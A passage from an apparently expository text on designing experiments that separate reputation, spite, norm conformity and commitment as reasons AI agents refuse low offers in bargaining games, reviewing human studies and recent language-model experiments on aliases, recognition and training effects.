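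The agent's predictions about public acts matter as much as its predictions about private ones. If it expects the same offer after a public refusal as after a public acceptance, it sees no reputation to gain in either condition, so equal refusal rates don't show whether it would pursue a reputation it thought it could gain.

As a second check, the experimenter can offer the agent a $2 badge that adds 75 cents to the offer of every later proposer who sees it. With four proposers to come, an agent that cares about its own money should buy the badge if they will see it and decline if they won't. An agent that buys a badge they won't see has misunderstood the rules or doesn't believe them, so its private refusals aren't evidence of spite. If an agent declines that badge but still refuses the $2 offer in private, it is much less likely to be protecting a reputation with later proposers.

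Experimenters need to control for how the promise is worded. When Chen deleted one sentence telling agents they would receive nothing either way, one model's share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. A sentence about privacy could shift behavior just as easily by making the situation sound illicit or important. Testing several phrasings would show whether the effect depends on the meaning rather than the wording. A narrower promise also helps. "No later proposer will learn your choice" can be true, and the experimenter can support it by showing the agent exactly what the next proposer will receive.

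With that sentence, the experimenter still watches in both conditions. In the study by Ma and colleagues, this was enough to hide the effect of the other audience. The experimenter can't honestly claim to be absent, but can vary the consequences of being watched. The experimenter could tell half of the agents that developers will use the transcripts to train later models and the other half that they won't, provided both statements are true. Crossing this with whether later proposers see the refusal gives four conditions. If an agent refuses $2 in three of them and accepts only when neither audience can act on its choice, either audience alone was enough to sustain its refusals.

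## Varying whether partners can recognise each other

A record changes how others treat an agent only if they can tie the record to that agent. Suppose eight responders share a log that shows one refusal of $2 but not who made it. In the running example, a later proposer who recognizes the refuser offers it 75 cents more on average. If the proposer can't tell the eight apart and spreads this increase evenly over them, the refuser gains about 9 cents per encounter. Refusing costs $2 either way, but over the four encounters to come it earns back about 38 cents if the log has no names and $3 if it does.

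### Who learns from a refusal

A refusal can directly deter the proposer who made the offer, but this improves the agent's later treatment only if that proposer returns and recognizes the agent. A refusal can also impress third parties, who may then treat the agent better even if the original proposer never returns. The GPT-4o agents in the experiment by Cross and colleagues were in this second position, because the selfish Helper they fined was gone by the time a newcomer decided how much to send them. Both count as reputation-building, with different audiences.

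Finally, a refusal can change how proposers treat everyone who shares the agent's label, such as all copies of one model. In the example with the nameless log, the other seven responders collect $2.62 of the $3. An agent that cares only about its own money has little reason to give some up for their benefit, but one that counts its copies' gains as its own should still refuse.

### Matching schemes and aliases

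Experimenters control recognition mainly by choosing who plays with whom. With fixed partners, the same players stay together in every round. With random strangers, the experimenter reshuffles the groups each round, so players might meet again without knowing it, while with *perfect* strangers no two players meet twice. *Partners versus Strangers*, a review of such experiments, describes an early one by the economist Andreoni in which groups of five played ten rounds.

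Aliases give finer control, but hiding the agent from its partners has the opposite effect from hiding the partners from the agent. If the agent gets a new alias before each encounter, and knows it, it has no reputational incentive, because its partners can't treat it differently for anything it did earlier. It can still recognize a proposer who cheated it last week and take revenge. If instead the partners get new aliases and the agent keeps its name, the agent can't identify the cheat, but its partners can still link it to its past behavior. Deleting names from a history can have either effect, depending on whether the agent or its partners read the edited version.

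The table shows which purposes a refusal could serve under each design. Partners may return unless the table rules it out.

| Design | Deter this partner | Impress third parties | Avenge an earlier act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner, nobody else informed | yes | no | yes |
| Random strangers without names | barely | no | no |
| Perfect strangers without names | no | no | no |
| Perfect strangers, agent has a lasting public name | no | yes | no |
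| Agent gets fresh aliases, partners keep public names | no | no | yes |
| Partners get fresh aliases, agent keeps its public name | yes | yes | no |

Spite, inequity aversion and a commitment to refuse anything under $4 all predict a refusal in every row. So does retaliation for the $2 offer itself, because the agent can punish whoever just made the offer without knowing who they are. To isolate revenge for an earlier act, the experimenter should set the present offer by lottery and vary only whether the agent can recognize a proposer who cheated it before.

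### Partners and strangers in human experiments

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) compared partners with strangers. In groups of four, each person received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. In some conditions, members then saw the contributions and could fine each other. A one-point fine cost 1 token to impose and took 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round, and larger fines cost progressively more. Partners stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while the experimenters regrouped strangers every round from a pool of 24 people.

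Even Partners couldn't follow each other individually. The screen listed the other three contributions in a new random order each round, and nobody learned who had fined them. So a Partner could improve the group's later behavior but couldn't become known as a punisher. Average contributions were:

| | Partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Without fines, all rounds | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| With fines, all rounds | 17.0 | 11.5 |
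| With fines, last round | 18.2 | 12.3 |

Partners also punished free riding more severely per token than Strangers did. Each token by which a person's contribution fell short of the others' average drew about 0.42 additional punishment points among Partners and 0.24 among Strangers. This rate is a better measure than the number of fines because Partners soon gave each other less to punish. Among Partners, 57 percent of contributions were within two tokens of the others' average, compared with 26 percent among Strangers.

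Direct deterrence predicts the extra severity. After a fine, Partners who had contributed less than the maximum gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. An increase of that size returned 1.84 tokens to every group member for each round it lasted. Fined Strangers gave more 78 percent of the time, by 3.8 tokens, but most of the benefit went to people other than the punisher.

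Random rematching didn't quite remove the incentive to deter, because Strangers could meet again. They had almost no chance of drawing the same three people in the next round, but the chance of meeting any particular one of them was 3 in 23. After round 1, two Strangers could expect to meet again 1.2 times over the remaining nine rounds. If a fine permanently raised the target's contribution by 3.8 tokens, it would earn the punisher about 1.8 tokens, more than the cost of the smallest fine.

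Fehr and Gächter closed this gap by running two Perfect Strangers sessions. Participants in these sessions fined free riders as heavily as ordinary Strangers did, and continued to do so in the last round. Many people will evidently punish even when they can't meet the target again or earn a reputation.

However, deterrence may not fully explain the extra severity among Partners. In the last round, when no further interaction was coming, Partners still contributed more than Strangers (18.2 tokens versus 12.3). Fehr and Gächter attribute this gap to the groups' different experiences. Partners had spent nine rounds learning what their group expected, so fixed matching had given them a shared standard as well as the prospect of future rounds together.

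Hiding partners' identities may also misdirect revenge instead of preventing it. Fehr and Gächter suggest that some people who were fined assumed that high contributors were responsible, and fined high contributors in the next round without knowing whether they had the right target. An AI agent that did this would seem to be punishing cooperators out of spite.

Teo gave Qwen 2.5 agents the same endowment and returns and kept them in fixed groups with anonymous contributions. Reshuffling the groups every round would be a simple way to test whether the agents' fines depend on meeting the target again.

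### Learning agents with and without identities

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) reports an early comparison of this kind with AI agents. It used a video game called Clean Up, in which five players collect apples from an orchard. The apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. The researchers trained 120 reinforcement-learning agents for an identifiable condition and another 120 for an anonymous one, and had 120 people play both. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable.

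The researchers built a concern for reputation into the agents' reward, so the agents didn't have to discover that a good reputation benefits them. An agent lost between 2.4 and 3 units of reward for each unit by which its cleaning fell below the group average, and between 0.16 and 0.2 for each unit above it. This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, applied to contributions instead of money. The experiment shows how this concern affects agents that have it, but not whether agents rewarded only for apples would develop it.

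*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the anonymity worked in the same experiment. Other players all appeared in one color. People received no figures for how much the others had cleaned, and agents received corrupted ones. Because this hid both identities and contributions, the comparison can't isolate the effect of recognition. Anonymity also disrupted the information on which the agents' concern for reputation depended, so their drop in cleaning is unsurprising.

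Earlier Clean Up agents cooperated because of a built-in inequity aversion, which depends on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them. In the later paper, Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity shouldn't affect such agents, but they didn't test this. Players in the 2021 version could also give up 4 points to take 40 from another player, a form of costly punishment in which the punisher loses very little, but the main results concern cleaning.

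### Group loyalty that came from copying

Chen studied in much more detail how language models use names, group labels and history. Fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models played in about 4,400 small societies. In the standard version, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom.

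Each agent then made a series of one-shot decisions, with no memory of the previous one. The conditions came in matched pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent saw the log, whether it saw group labels, or whether it dealt with familiar agents, strangers, or familiar agents under new aliases. Chen measured favoritism as the points the agent gave to the candidate from its own group minus the points it gave to the other candidate.

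The results depended on whether the agent had to give away all 10 points (the costless task) or could keep some or all of them (the costly task). With GPT-5.6 Terra, a group label alone produced 9.6 points of favoritism in the costless task and 2.3 in the costly one. The log added 0.4 points in the costless task, where the label had already pushed favoritism almost to its maximum, and 7.8 in the costly one. According to Chen, every earlier one-shot study of this kind with language models had used a costless task. Those studies may therefore have recorded models acting out group membership when doing so lost them no points.

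When group labels were hidden, agents kept favoring former members of their own group. This favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when Chen gave the same candidates fresh aliases, so what looked like lasting loyalty depended on recognizing individuals from the log. When labels were visible, aliases made almost no difference on 11 models, and most models also favored strangers who carried the right label.

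Chen then replaced the real logs with scripted ones. In the first script, each group favored itself. In the second, everybody split the points evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In the fourth, each group favored itself, but the candidate from the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and the candidate from the other group had been generous. The table gives favoritism in the costly task for four of the models. Negative numbers mean that the outsider received more.

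| Model | Groups favored themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All 18 models turned against their own group in the third script, which agents with a fixed loyalty to it wouldn't have done. Chen concludes that the models were conforming to the behavior they had observed. The last column shows that an individual's record can override this conformity, as it did in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The four smallest sided with the group. Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but hardly any favoritism toward its own, so conformity doesn't fully explain every model's behavior.

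Chen's results also suggest that a single act does little for a group's standing. When the log showed one member cheating, 14 of 15 models cut that member's share to zero, but favoritism toward uninvolved members of its group changed by less than a point in 14 of 15. A winner sharing a prize did almost nothing for the other members' standing either. If the proposers were models like these, an agent that refused $2 once to help all its copies would probably give up the money without helping them.

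The size of these effects depends on the prompt. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini. Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for the nine stronger models.

### Norms as a rival explanation for punishment

Chen's study measures how agents allocate points, not whether they punish. An agent that gives a cheat nothing can keep the points or give them to someone else, so it loses nothing by withholding them. The closest thing to a sanction was an option to give up 1 point to publicly disavow a group member, which took no points from that member. On 14 of 15 models, 96 to 100 percent of agents did this after a member cheated. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, that share fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3. So on some models, the decision to disavow a cheat depended heavily on what the group seemed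 to approve of, even though disavowing meant losing a point.

The same could happen with refusals. An agent that has watched other responders refuse $2 may refuse it too because that appears to be the custom. Deleting the names from its log would remove the responders' reputations but not the norm, since the agent could still see that responders refuse low offers.

An experimenter can test for norm conformity using two scripted histories with the same offers. Earlier responders refuse $2 in one history and accept it in the other. A proposer the agent has never met then offers it $2 in a private, final encounter. An agent with a spite parameter σ of 0.3 should refuse after either history, whereas a conformist should refuse only after the first. However, the first history might also make $2 seem more insulting, so a refusal could be retaliation. Letting a lottery set the final offer removes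 the insult. If the agent still refuses only after the first history, it is probably copying the earlier responders.

Fehr and Gächter's Partners had both a shared past and a shared future, and scripted histories can also separate these. All agents would read the same ten rounds, then the experimenter would tell half of them that they will meet these partners again and the other half that they won't. Any difference in punishment between the two groups must then come from whether they expect to meet again.

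Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Memory Curse* that the content of a history can strongly affect cooperation even when the partner stays the same. Copies of one model played a trust game repeatedly and could see the last 80 rounds. Replacing 78 of those rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation substantially restored cooperation in all five models tested. The edit changed the partner's apparent behaviour but not its identity, the reverse of deleting names. Because each agent had only one partner, the experiment can't show whether the agents formed a better opinion of that partner or conformed to a friendlier record.

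### When an alias leaks

An alias fails if something else identifies the agent, and writing style often does. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four model families had written each anonymized political analysis. It was right 70 percent of the time without examples and 99.6 percent of the time with 40 labeled examples. Llama-3.3-70B was right only 39 percent of the time with examples, so whether an alias works depends partly on which model is reading the text.

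Behavior can identify an agent just as well. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports a classifier that told 14 frontier models apart by what they did on web pages, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of up to 96 percent. Agents may also identify themselves. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of traps for AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, the agents gave their true model name in 89 percent of runs when the trap included a request for it.

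The models themselves are less reliable at recognition. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that when models had to name the exact model that wrote a text, their accuracy was close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Those models were older than Dietrich's and had more candidates to choose from.

All of these leaks reveal which model an agent runs on, but not which agent it is. If every responder is a copy of the same model, a proposer that recognizes the model still can't tell which copy refused $2, so the leak affects only how it treats the copies as a group. If each responder runs on a different model, recognizing the model identifies the agent, and the alias no longer hides it. Experimenters should therefore use several copies of each model and limit messages to numbers in a fixed format.

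Shared weights are also a problem because an agent may behave differently toward a partner it believes is a copy of itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 play a 20-round public goods game with 10 points a round. They told each model that its partner was either "another AI agent" or the model itself, although the two were playing each other. When both were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself. When Sonnet was told to maximize its own payoff and GPT-4o to put collective welfare first, Sonnet contributed 3.9 points more per round if told it was playing itself. In a second study with reworded prompts, no rule reminders and no request for reasoning, the differences shrank to 1.3 points at most. An agent that suspects the proposer is a copy of itself could therefore respond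 differently to a $2 offer, but the direction is hard to predict.

Before relying on an alias, an experimenter can measure how well it hides the agent's identity. The experimenter shows fresh copies of a proposer what it would see when it next meets the agent under a new alias, along with the records of all eight earlier responders, and asks them to pick out the agent's record. Guessing would succeed one time in eight. If the copies succeed half the time, refusing an offer can still give the agent up to half the reputational benefit it had without the alias. As with a doubted promise of privacy, that can be enough to justify refusing $2 when many encounters remain.

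## Commitment: carrying out a threat that no longer pays

Suppose a responder announces before play that it will refuse any offer under $4. Its last proposer offers $2 anyway, and nobody else will ever learn how the responder answers. The threat didn't get a better offer from this proposer, and carrying it out can't get one from anyone else. If the responder still refuses because of the policy it fixed earlier, it is acting from commitment.

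Making the threat was sensible even though carrying it out no longer pays. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) credit Thomas Schelling with first explaining in 1956 how a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. If the responder can't accept less than $4, a proposer who knows this should offer $4 and keep $6, since a lower offer would earn nothing. If the responder is still free to accept $2, the proposer has reason to expect it to do so.

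### What holds an agent to its threat

One solution is an external bond, such as a contract or a piece of code that removes the choice or makes giving in expensive. A contract that fines the responder $3 for accepting less than $4 turns a $2 offer into a loss of $1. Even a responder who cared only about money would then refuse, so refusing is not evidence of spite or resolve. The earlier decision to sign is what needs explaining. Sending someone else to bargain can have the same effect. In an experiment that Chlaß and Miettinen review, players benefited from bargaining through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. A developer who publishes an AI agent's reward might benefit in the same way.

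A resolute agent has no such bond. It could accept the $2 but refuses because of the policy it adopted earlier. If the experimenter cancels the contract, an agent that was only avoiding the fine takes the money, while a resolute agent keeps refusing until someone releases it from the policy.

An emotion can also commit someone to carrying out a threat. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) discuss this idea in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, citing a 1988 book by the economist Robert Frank. Someone who refuses low offers out of anger needs no contract or plan to do so, and others who foresee the anger have reason to offer more. Training could give an AI agent a similar disposition. Releasing the agent from any policy of refusing low offers may then not change its behavior, because it never adopted such a policy.

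Spite can serve this purpose too, since proposers should offer more to a responder they know to be spiteful. The difference is that a spiteful responder accepts once the proposer will keep the $8 either way, whereas a responder with a trained aversion to low offers may go on refusing.

Computer programs can make especially clear commitments if they can read each other's code before they act. If a responder's code refuses anything under $4, the proposer's program can find that rule and offer $4 without any announcement from the responder. Unlike an announcement, the code can't be a bluff, as long as the proposer can verify that it is the code that will run.

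A language model's weights contain no such readable line, but the proposer could run a copy of the model and offer it $2 a hundred times. If the copy refuses 95 times, offering $2 earns the proposer an expected 40 cents, while offering $4, which the model always accepts, earns $6. This test works even if the responder never announced anything, but it fails if the responder behaves differently when it suspects it is the copy.

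### Known beforehand or learned afterward

Reputation-building works only if others learn of the act afterward, while commitment works only if others know or predict the policy beforehand. Suppose a responder has a rule of refusing $2, and the proposer knows this with probability p, offering $4 if it knows and $2 if it doesn't. The responder earns $4p on average, whereas a responder without the rule always earns $2. Adopting the rule therefore pays if p is above 1/2, however many encounters remain and whoever hears about the refusal.

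An experimenter can separate commitment from reputation-building by running two conditions. In the first, every proposer sees the responder's policy before making an offer, but nobody learns about refusals. In the second, later proposers learn about refusals, but no proposer sees the policy. The responder has to know which condition applies before it chooses a policy, and the $2 offer should come early, while a reputation can still influence later offers.

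| Responder | Policy visible, refusal hidden | Policy hidden, refusal visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation-builder | accepts $2 | refuses |
| Agent that commits when it pays | refuses | accepts $2 |
| Spiteful (σ above 1/4) or inequity-averse (α above 1/3) | refuses | refuses |
| Agent with a fixed disposition against low offers | refuses | refuses |

A successful threat never has to be carried out. Proposers who see the policy offer $4, so the experimenter observes no refusals. Including a few proposers who offer $2 regardless of the policy solves this problem. If they make up a tenth of the total, the policy still earns an average of $3.60 per encounter, and the agent occasionally has to act on it.

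A disposition to retaliate brings no benefit if nobody foresees it. Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2024), in *Deterring Exploitation*, had 328 students in Osaka play a one-shot game in which a proposer could take any share of a responder's 1,000 yen. In the standard version, responders could only destroy their own money, which also reduced what the proposer got from them. In another version, they could instead destroy the proposer's money at no cost. Responders often did, yet proposers took 59 percent on average, not significantly different from the 54 percent in the standard version. The average fell to 36 percent only when retaliation was free and proposers could also give money. Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that taking looked worse when giving was possible, so proposers expected harsher retaliation, which would explain why the responders' readiness to retaliate protected them only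 in that version.

### Offering a chance to bind

Another approach is to have the responder name the lowest offer it will accept, and vary whether the proposer sees this number before making an offer. A hidden minimum can't influence the offer, so a responder that cares only about its own money should accept any positive amount. If the minimum is visible and binding, the same responder should demand nearly everything. A spiteful responder with a σ of 1/4 would set a minimum of $2 if it were hidden and a higher one if it were visible. The hidden minimum reflects how much the agent values refusal itself, and the increase when the minimum becomes visible reflects its use of commitment.

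Chlaß and Miettinen ran this comparison with people. Pairs divided €12, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary game, the proposer made an offer without seeing the responder's minimum. In a second version, the proposer saw the minimum first and the responder could not lower it afterward. A purely selfish responder should then demand €10, since the proposer would get €2 either way. Responders committed to about half the money. They were significantly less greedy than proposers in the ordinary game, although their strategic position was the same.

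Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this restraint mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. A selfish responder may also choose a moderate commitment out of worry about spiteful proposers. A responder who demands €9 leaves the proposer with €3, and the proposer can give up €1 to deprive the responder of €9 by making an offer that fails. A proposer with a σ above 1/9 would do so.

In later rounds, nearly all pairs reached agreement when responders could commit, whereas refusals remained common in the ordinary game, as one would expect if visible minimums work by changing offers. Even deliberate commitments were not always calculated, however. In a third version, where both sides could commit at the same time, many proposers committed to an even split even though they had nothing to gain from it, because they could wait, see the responder's minimum and match it.

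### Refusing when no threat could have worked

An experimenter can also let the proposer divide the $10 in the belief that the agent has no say, and only then tell the agent that it may refuse. A threat could not have raised this offer, whether the agent announced it or the proposer predicted it or read it in the agent's code. An agent that adopts commitments only where they benefit it should take the $2, unless it already holds a broad rule that covers surprises. If it refuses without such a rule, it has a preference about the payoffs, a grievance against the proposer or a disposition to refuse regardless of strategy.

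*The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) removed the strategic value of a refusal in a different way, by hiding responses from proposers until the session ended. The 96 proposers, in Jerusalem and Bonn, chose between splitting 10 points evenly and keeping 8. Each met eight different responders, so a refusal could only improve offers to other responders. Responders turned down 40.6 percent of the unequal offers when proposers saw refusals immediately and 22.5 percent when refusals were hidden. The gap almost disappeared in the last two rounds, when a refusal could influence few later offers. Visible refusals fell from 39.8 percent in the first half to 29.1 percent in the second, while hidden ones barely changed.

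The hidden refusals are consistent with commitment, which should not depend on whether anyone later learns of the refusal or on how many rounds are left. But each refusal also took 8 points from the proposer, so spite, inequity aversion and payback could explain them just as well. The impunity game rules out those explanations because the proposer keeps its share whatever the responder does.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues compared the games in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). Between 60 and 70 percent of responders refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 30 to 40 percent in the impunity game. The rate was similar in a private impunity game, where the proposer would never learn of the refusal, so these responders weren't refusing in order to send a message. Refusing cost them money and widened the gap between them and the proposer.

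Yamagishi and colleagues interpret the result as emotional commitment. On this view, anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences of their actions. This keeps their behavior consistent, which preserves their integrity and, over time, a reputation for reliability. The emotion is useful because it preserves this reputation, but people need not be thinking about their reputation when they refuse.

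The experiment supports part of this account, since some people evidently refuse even when refusing achieves nothing that the payoff-based motives would value. But protecting the proposer's money cut refusals in half, so anger does not make everyone ignore consequences. A refusal that achieves nothing for the responder could equally come from confusion, self-image or habit.

Participants also had reason to feel watched, because in two of the three studies they gave an experimenter their decisions in sealed envelopes, which the experimenter later returned with any money they had earned. But 31 percent still refused when Ma and colleagues used a ballot box, so suspicion of being watched can't explain all of the private refusals.

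Confusion doesn't seem to explain them all either. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, admitted only people who had correctly answered three questions about the rules. The 723 participants in their private impunity game still set an average minimum of 3.1 cents out of 10, against 4.0 cents in the ultimatum game. These minimums are weaker evidence than refusals of real offers, because participants lose money only if the offer falls below their minimum, and 61 percent of the proposers in the impunity game offered half.

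In a second study, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara told some participants to do what they thought was morally right. The average minimum rose from 3.4 to 4.2 cents in the impunity game but did not change significantly in the ultimatum game. Participants had set their minimums before seeing any offer, so anger at a particular proposer can't explain the rise. A personal standard about which offers to accept explains it better. Such a standard is a commitment if the person keeps to it because they adopted it earlier. If they refuse because accepting would make them think less of themselves, the motive is self-image, and refusing benefits them immediately.

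Two studies of the ultimatum game also suggest that self-image plays a part in refusals. In *I'm Worth More than That* (2010), Dunn, Makarova and colleagues found that people with a more positive disposition refused more unfair offers, which is hard to explain as a failure to control negative emotions. Yamagishi moved toward a different explanation in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), which describes refusal as a tacit strategy for avoiding an inferior status.

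The strongest evidence against emotional commitment comes from Buskens and colleagues. They had 156 students play 48 games in pairs that changed every round. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping 80 percent, without knowing whether the responder was playing the ultimatum or the impunity game, so the offers in the two games were equally unfair. Proposers received no feedback until the end. Responders refused 33.3 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5 percent in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game, and their frowns, recorded with electrodes, did not predict refusals.

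These results make it unlikely that anger alone commits most people to refusing, although the students reported their anger only afterward and rated it as fairly mild. An earlier, smaller study had instead suggested that anger leads people to refuse. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) scanned 15 students, who refused about 45 percent of the unfair offers. Those with more activity in the right anterior insula, a brain region associated with disgust and anger, refused more often. But the region is also active in pain and other states, so the scans aren't proof that anger caused the refusals.

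It is less clear why refusal rates in impunity games range from 6.5 percent to the 59 percent that Ma and colleagues found when an experimenter was watching. Being watched probably accounts for some of the difference. The students in the Buskens experiment switched back and forth between the two games, which may have made them notice that refusing was pointless in one of them. They also dealt with real proposers, whereas Takagishi and colleagues programmed the offers in advance. Among the responders wearing electrodes, only eight people made all 24 refusals in the impunity game. Perhaps a minority is firmly disposed to refuse, and the procedure affects how many others join them.

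With an AI agent, the experimenter can directly test explanations other than commitment. Asking the agent who gets what checks for confusion. Letting it accept the $2 and record an objection gives it another way to stand by its principles, which should reduce refusals that come from self-image. Habit is harder to rule out. If the agent can learn between games, further training on private games can show whether it drops the habit. If it can't, describing the choice in unfamiliar terms is a better check.

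### Obstinate bargainers and their imitators

Commitment also matters in holdout, when each side delays a deal, hoping the other will give in. In the standard model, by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, each of two bargainers is either ordinary or obstinate. An obstinate bargainer never gives in, and an ordinary one may pretend to be obstinate, as ordinary defenders do in the chain-store game. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) builds on this model.

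Suppose two agents are dividing $10. Each insists on $6, so whoever gives in gets $4. Each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5 percent. Waiting one more day costs an ordinary agent about 20 cents, which is 5 percent of $4, but gains it $2 if the other side gives in that day. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 10 percent chance of giving in each day, and in equilibrium both sides give in at a rate of 10 percent a day.

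If each agent has a 10 percent chance of being obstinate, the ordinary ones gradually drop out and the obstinate ones remain. Among agents on one side who are still holding out after 10 days, 27 percent are obstinate. The share rises to 74 percent after 20 days and 100 percent after about 23. The other 73 percent on day 10 are ordinary agents imitating obstinate ones, and up to that point the two types behave identically.

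In this model, an agent benefits from looking obstinate. If one agent has a 20 percent chance of being obstinate and a second has a 10 percent chance, the second gives in immediately half the time. This raises the first agent's expected payoff, if it is ordinary, from $4 to $5.

The timing of a concession reveals little about motive, because an ordinary agent in equilibrium is equally willing to give in now or later. Two agents with identical preferences may give in on day 2 and day 15. The experimenter therefore needs to remove the incentive to imitate commitment, for example by replacing the other side with a program that can't give in and telling the agent so. The agent then gains nothing by waiting, so an imitator should take the $4 at once.

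An agent that still refuses is probably not acting from spite or inequity aversion. Giving in would leave it with $4 and the other side with $6, so spite alone would make it hold out forever only if σ exceeded 2/3, and inequity aversion alone only if α exceeded 2. These thresholds are much higher than the 1/4 and 1/3 needed to refuse the $2 offer. An agent following a rule against accepting less than $6 would refuse without such extreme preferences.

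The agent may also have a policy of never yielding to unyielding programs, because an agent known to yield to them gives people a reason to build them. This policy is also a commitment, but it is aimed at the people who write the programs. It would serve no purpose if the experimenter set the program's demand by a random draw and told the agent so.

### One reputation across several negotiations

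An agent may hold out in a small dispute to protect its position in a larger one. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser model a central player who negotiates with two others at once, where all concessions are public. The central player is either obstinate in both negotiations or ordinary in both, so conceding to one opponent reveals to the other that it is ordinary.

Suppose an agent is dividing $10 with A and $100 with B, and each side insists on 60 percent. Giving in to A earns the agent $4. But B then learns that the agent is ordinary, and in the model an ordinary agent then gives in to B too, for $40. If there was a 25 percent chance that B would have given in first and left the agent with $60, giving in to A loses the agent an expected $5 (25 percent of the $20 difference, ignoring delay), which is more than the $4 it earns. An experimenter who saw only the negotiation with A might mistake the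 agent's refusal to give in for spite.

Hiding the negotiation with A from B should make an imitator more willing to settle with A, and settling the dispute with B first should have a similar effect. An agent committed to refusing less than 60 percent would hold out against A in every case.

In the model, the central player never does better in linked negotiations than it would in two separate ones, and it does worse if its initial reputation for obstinacy lies between those of its opponents. In that case the weaker opponent gains, especially when the central player has more at stake with the stronger one. The central player's loss remains even as the chance of anyone being obstinate becomes very small. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser compare this to a government that owes money to several groups of creditors and can't make a concession to one group without the others noticing. A language model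 that negotiates for many clients under one recognizable policy could face the same problem.

### Stubbornness from prompts and training

In recent studies of negotiation between language models, some agents held out, but often because their prompts told them to. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of projects that each needed four votes. A "hard-bargaining" agent's prompt told it to demand more than its fallback was worth and to concede only once better terms looked unlikely. Another agent's prompt secretly told it to prevent any agreement. Refusals by either agent are evidence that the model can follow a role, not that it is obstinate or spiteful.

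Like the experimenter, the other agents in this experiment had to work out why a party rejected a deal, since it could be a saboteur or a demanding but honest party. Agents that kept trust scores identified the saboteur within a few games. It helped that they saw many votes and public justifications from the same parties on different projects. A saboteur has to keep finding reasons to block deals, while an honest hard bargainer eventually accepts one that is good enough. An experimenter could use the same difference by offering a suspected holdout progressively better terms, since a committed agent should accept once its demand is met.

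A model's readiness to agree can be misleading too. In the baseline runs, GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement 99.5 percent of the time, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own fallback, was 67.8 percent. This reflects a failure to compare the deal with the fallback rather than useful flexibility. An agent that failed in the same way but rejected deals better than its fallback would look committed.

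Training can make one agent firmer than another even when both have the same instructions. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, gave 15 agents $100 each and the same instructions to keep as much as they could while other agents asked for donations. The share of games in which an agent refused the opening request ranged from 27 to 100 percent. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on persuasive dialogues that contained almost no refusals raised the share of the money it gave away from 12 to 84 percent. Training a smaller model to imitate two agents that never lost cut the share it gave away from 95 to 1 percent.

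An agent that refuses a donation request keeps its money, so its refusal isn't holdout. The experiment shows that training can install or remove a habit of refusing, but not that the habit persists when refusing means giving up money. To test this, the requester could offer the trained model $10 for $2, with payment guaranteed. If the model understands the deal and still refuses, its trained disposition is working like a commitment, even though it never made a threat.

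## Removing parts of the agent: rewards, inputs, prompts and internal features

An ablation removes part of the agent while keeping the game the same. The part can be a term in its reward, one of its inputs, a sentence in its prompt or a pattern in its internal activity. This helps when changing what the agent stands to gain, by hiding its refusals or shortening the game, doesn't reveal why it refuses. An agent that refuses $2 in private and in the last round may be spiteful, or it may have a habit left over from training. Retraining it without any reward for the proposer's losses can show whether it needed that reward to learn to refuse.

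### Retraining an agent or removing a part afterward

Researchers can ablate a reinforcement-learning agent by training a new agent without a part, which shows whether the agent needed that part to learn the refusal. They can also remove the part from a trained agent while keeping its weights fixed, which shows whether the refusal depends on that part now.

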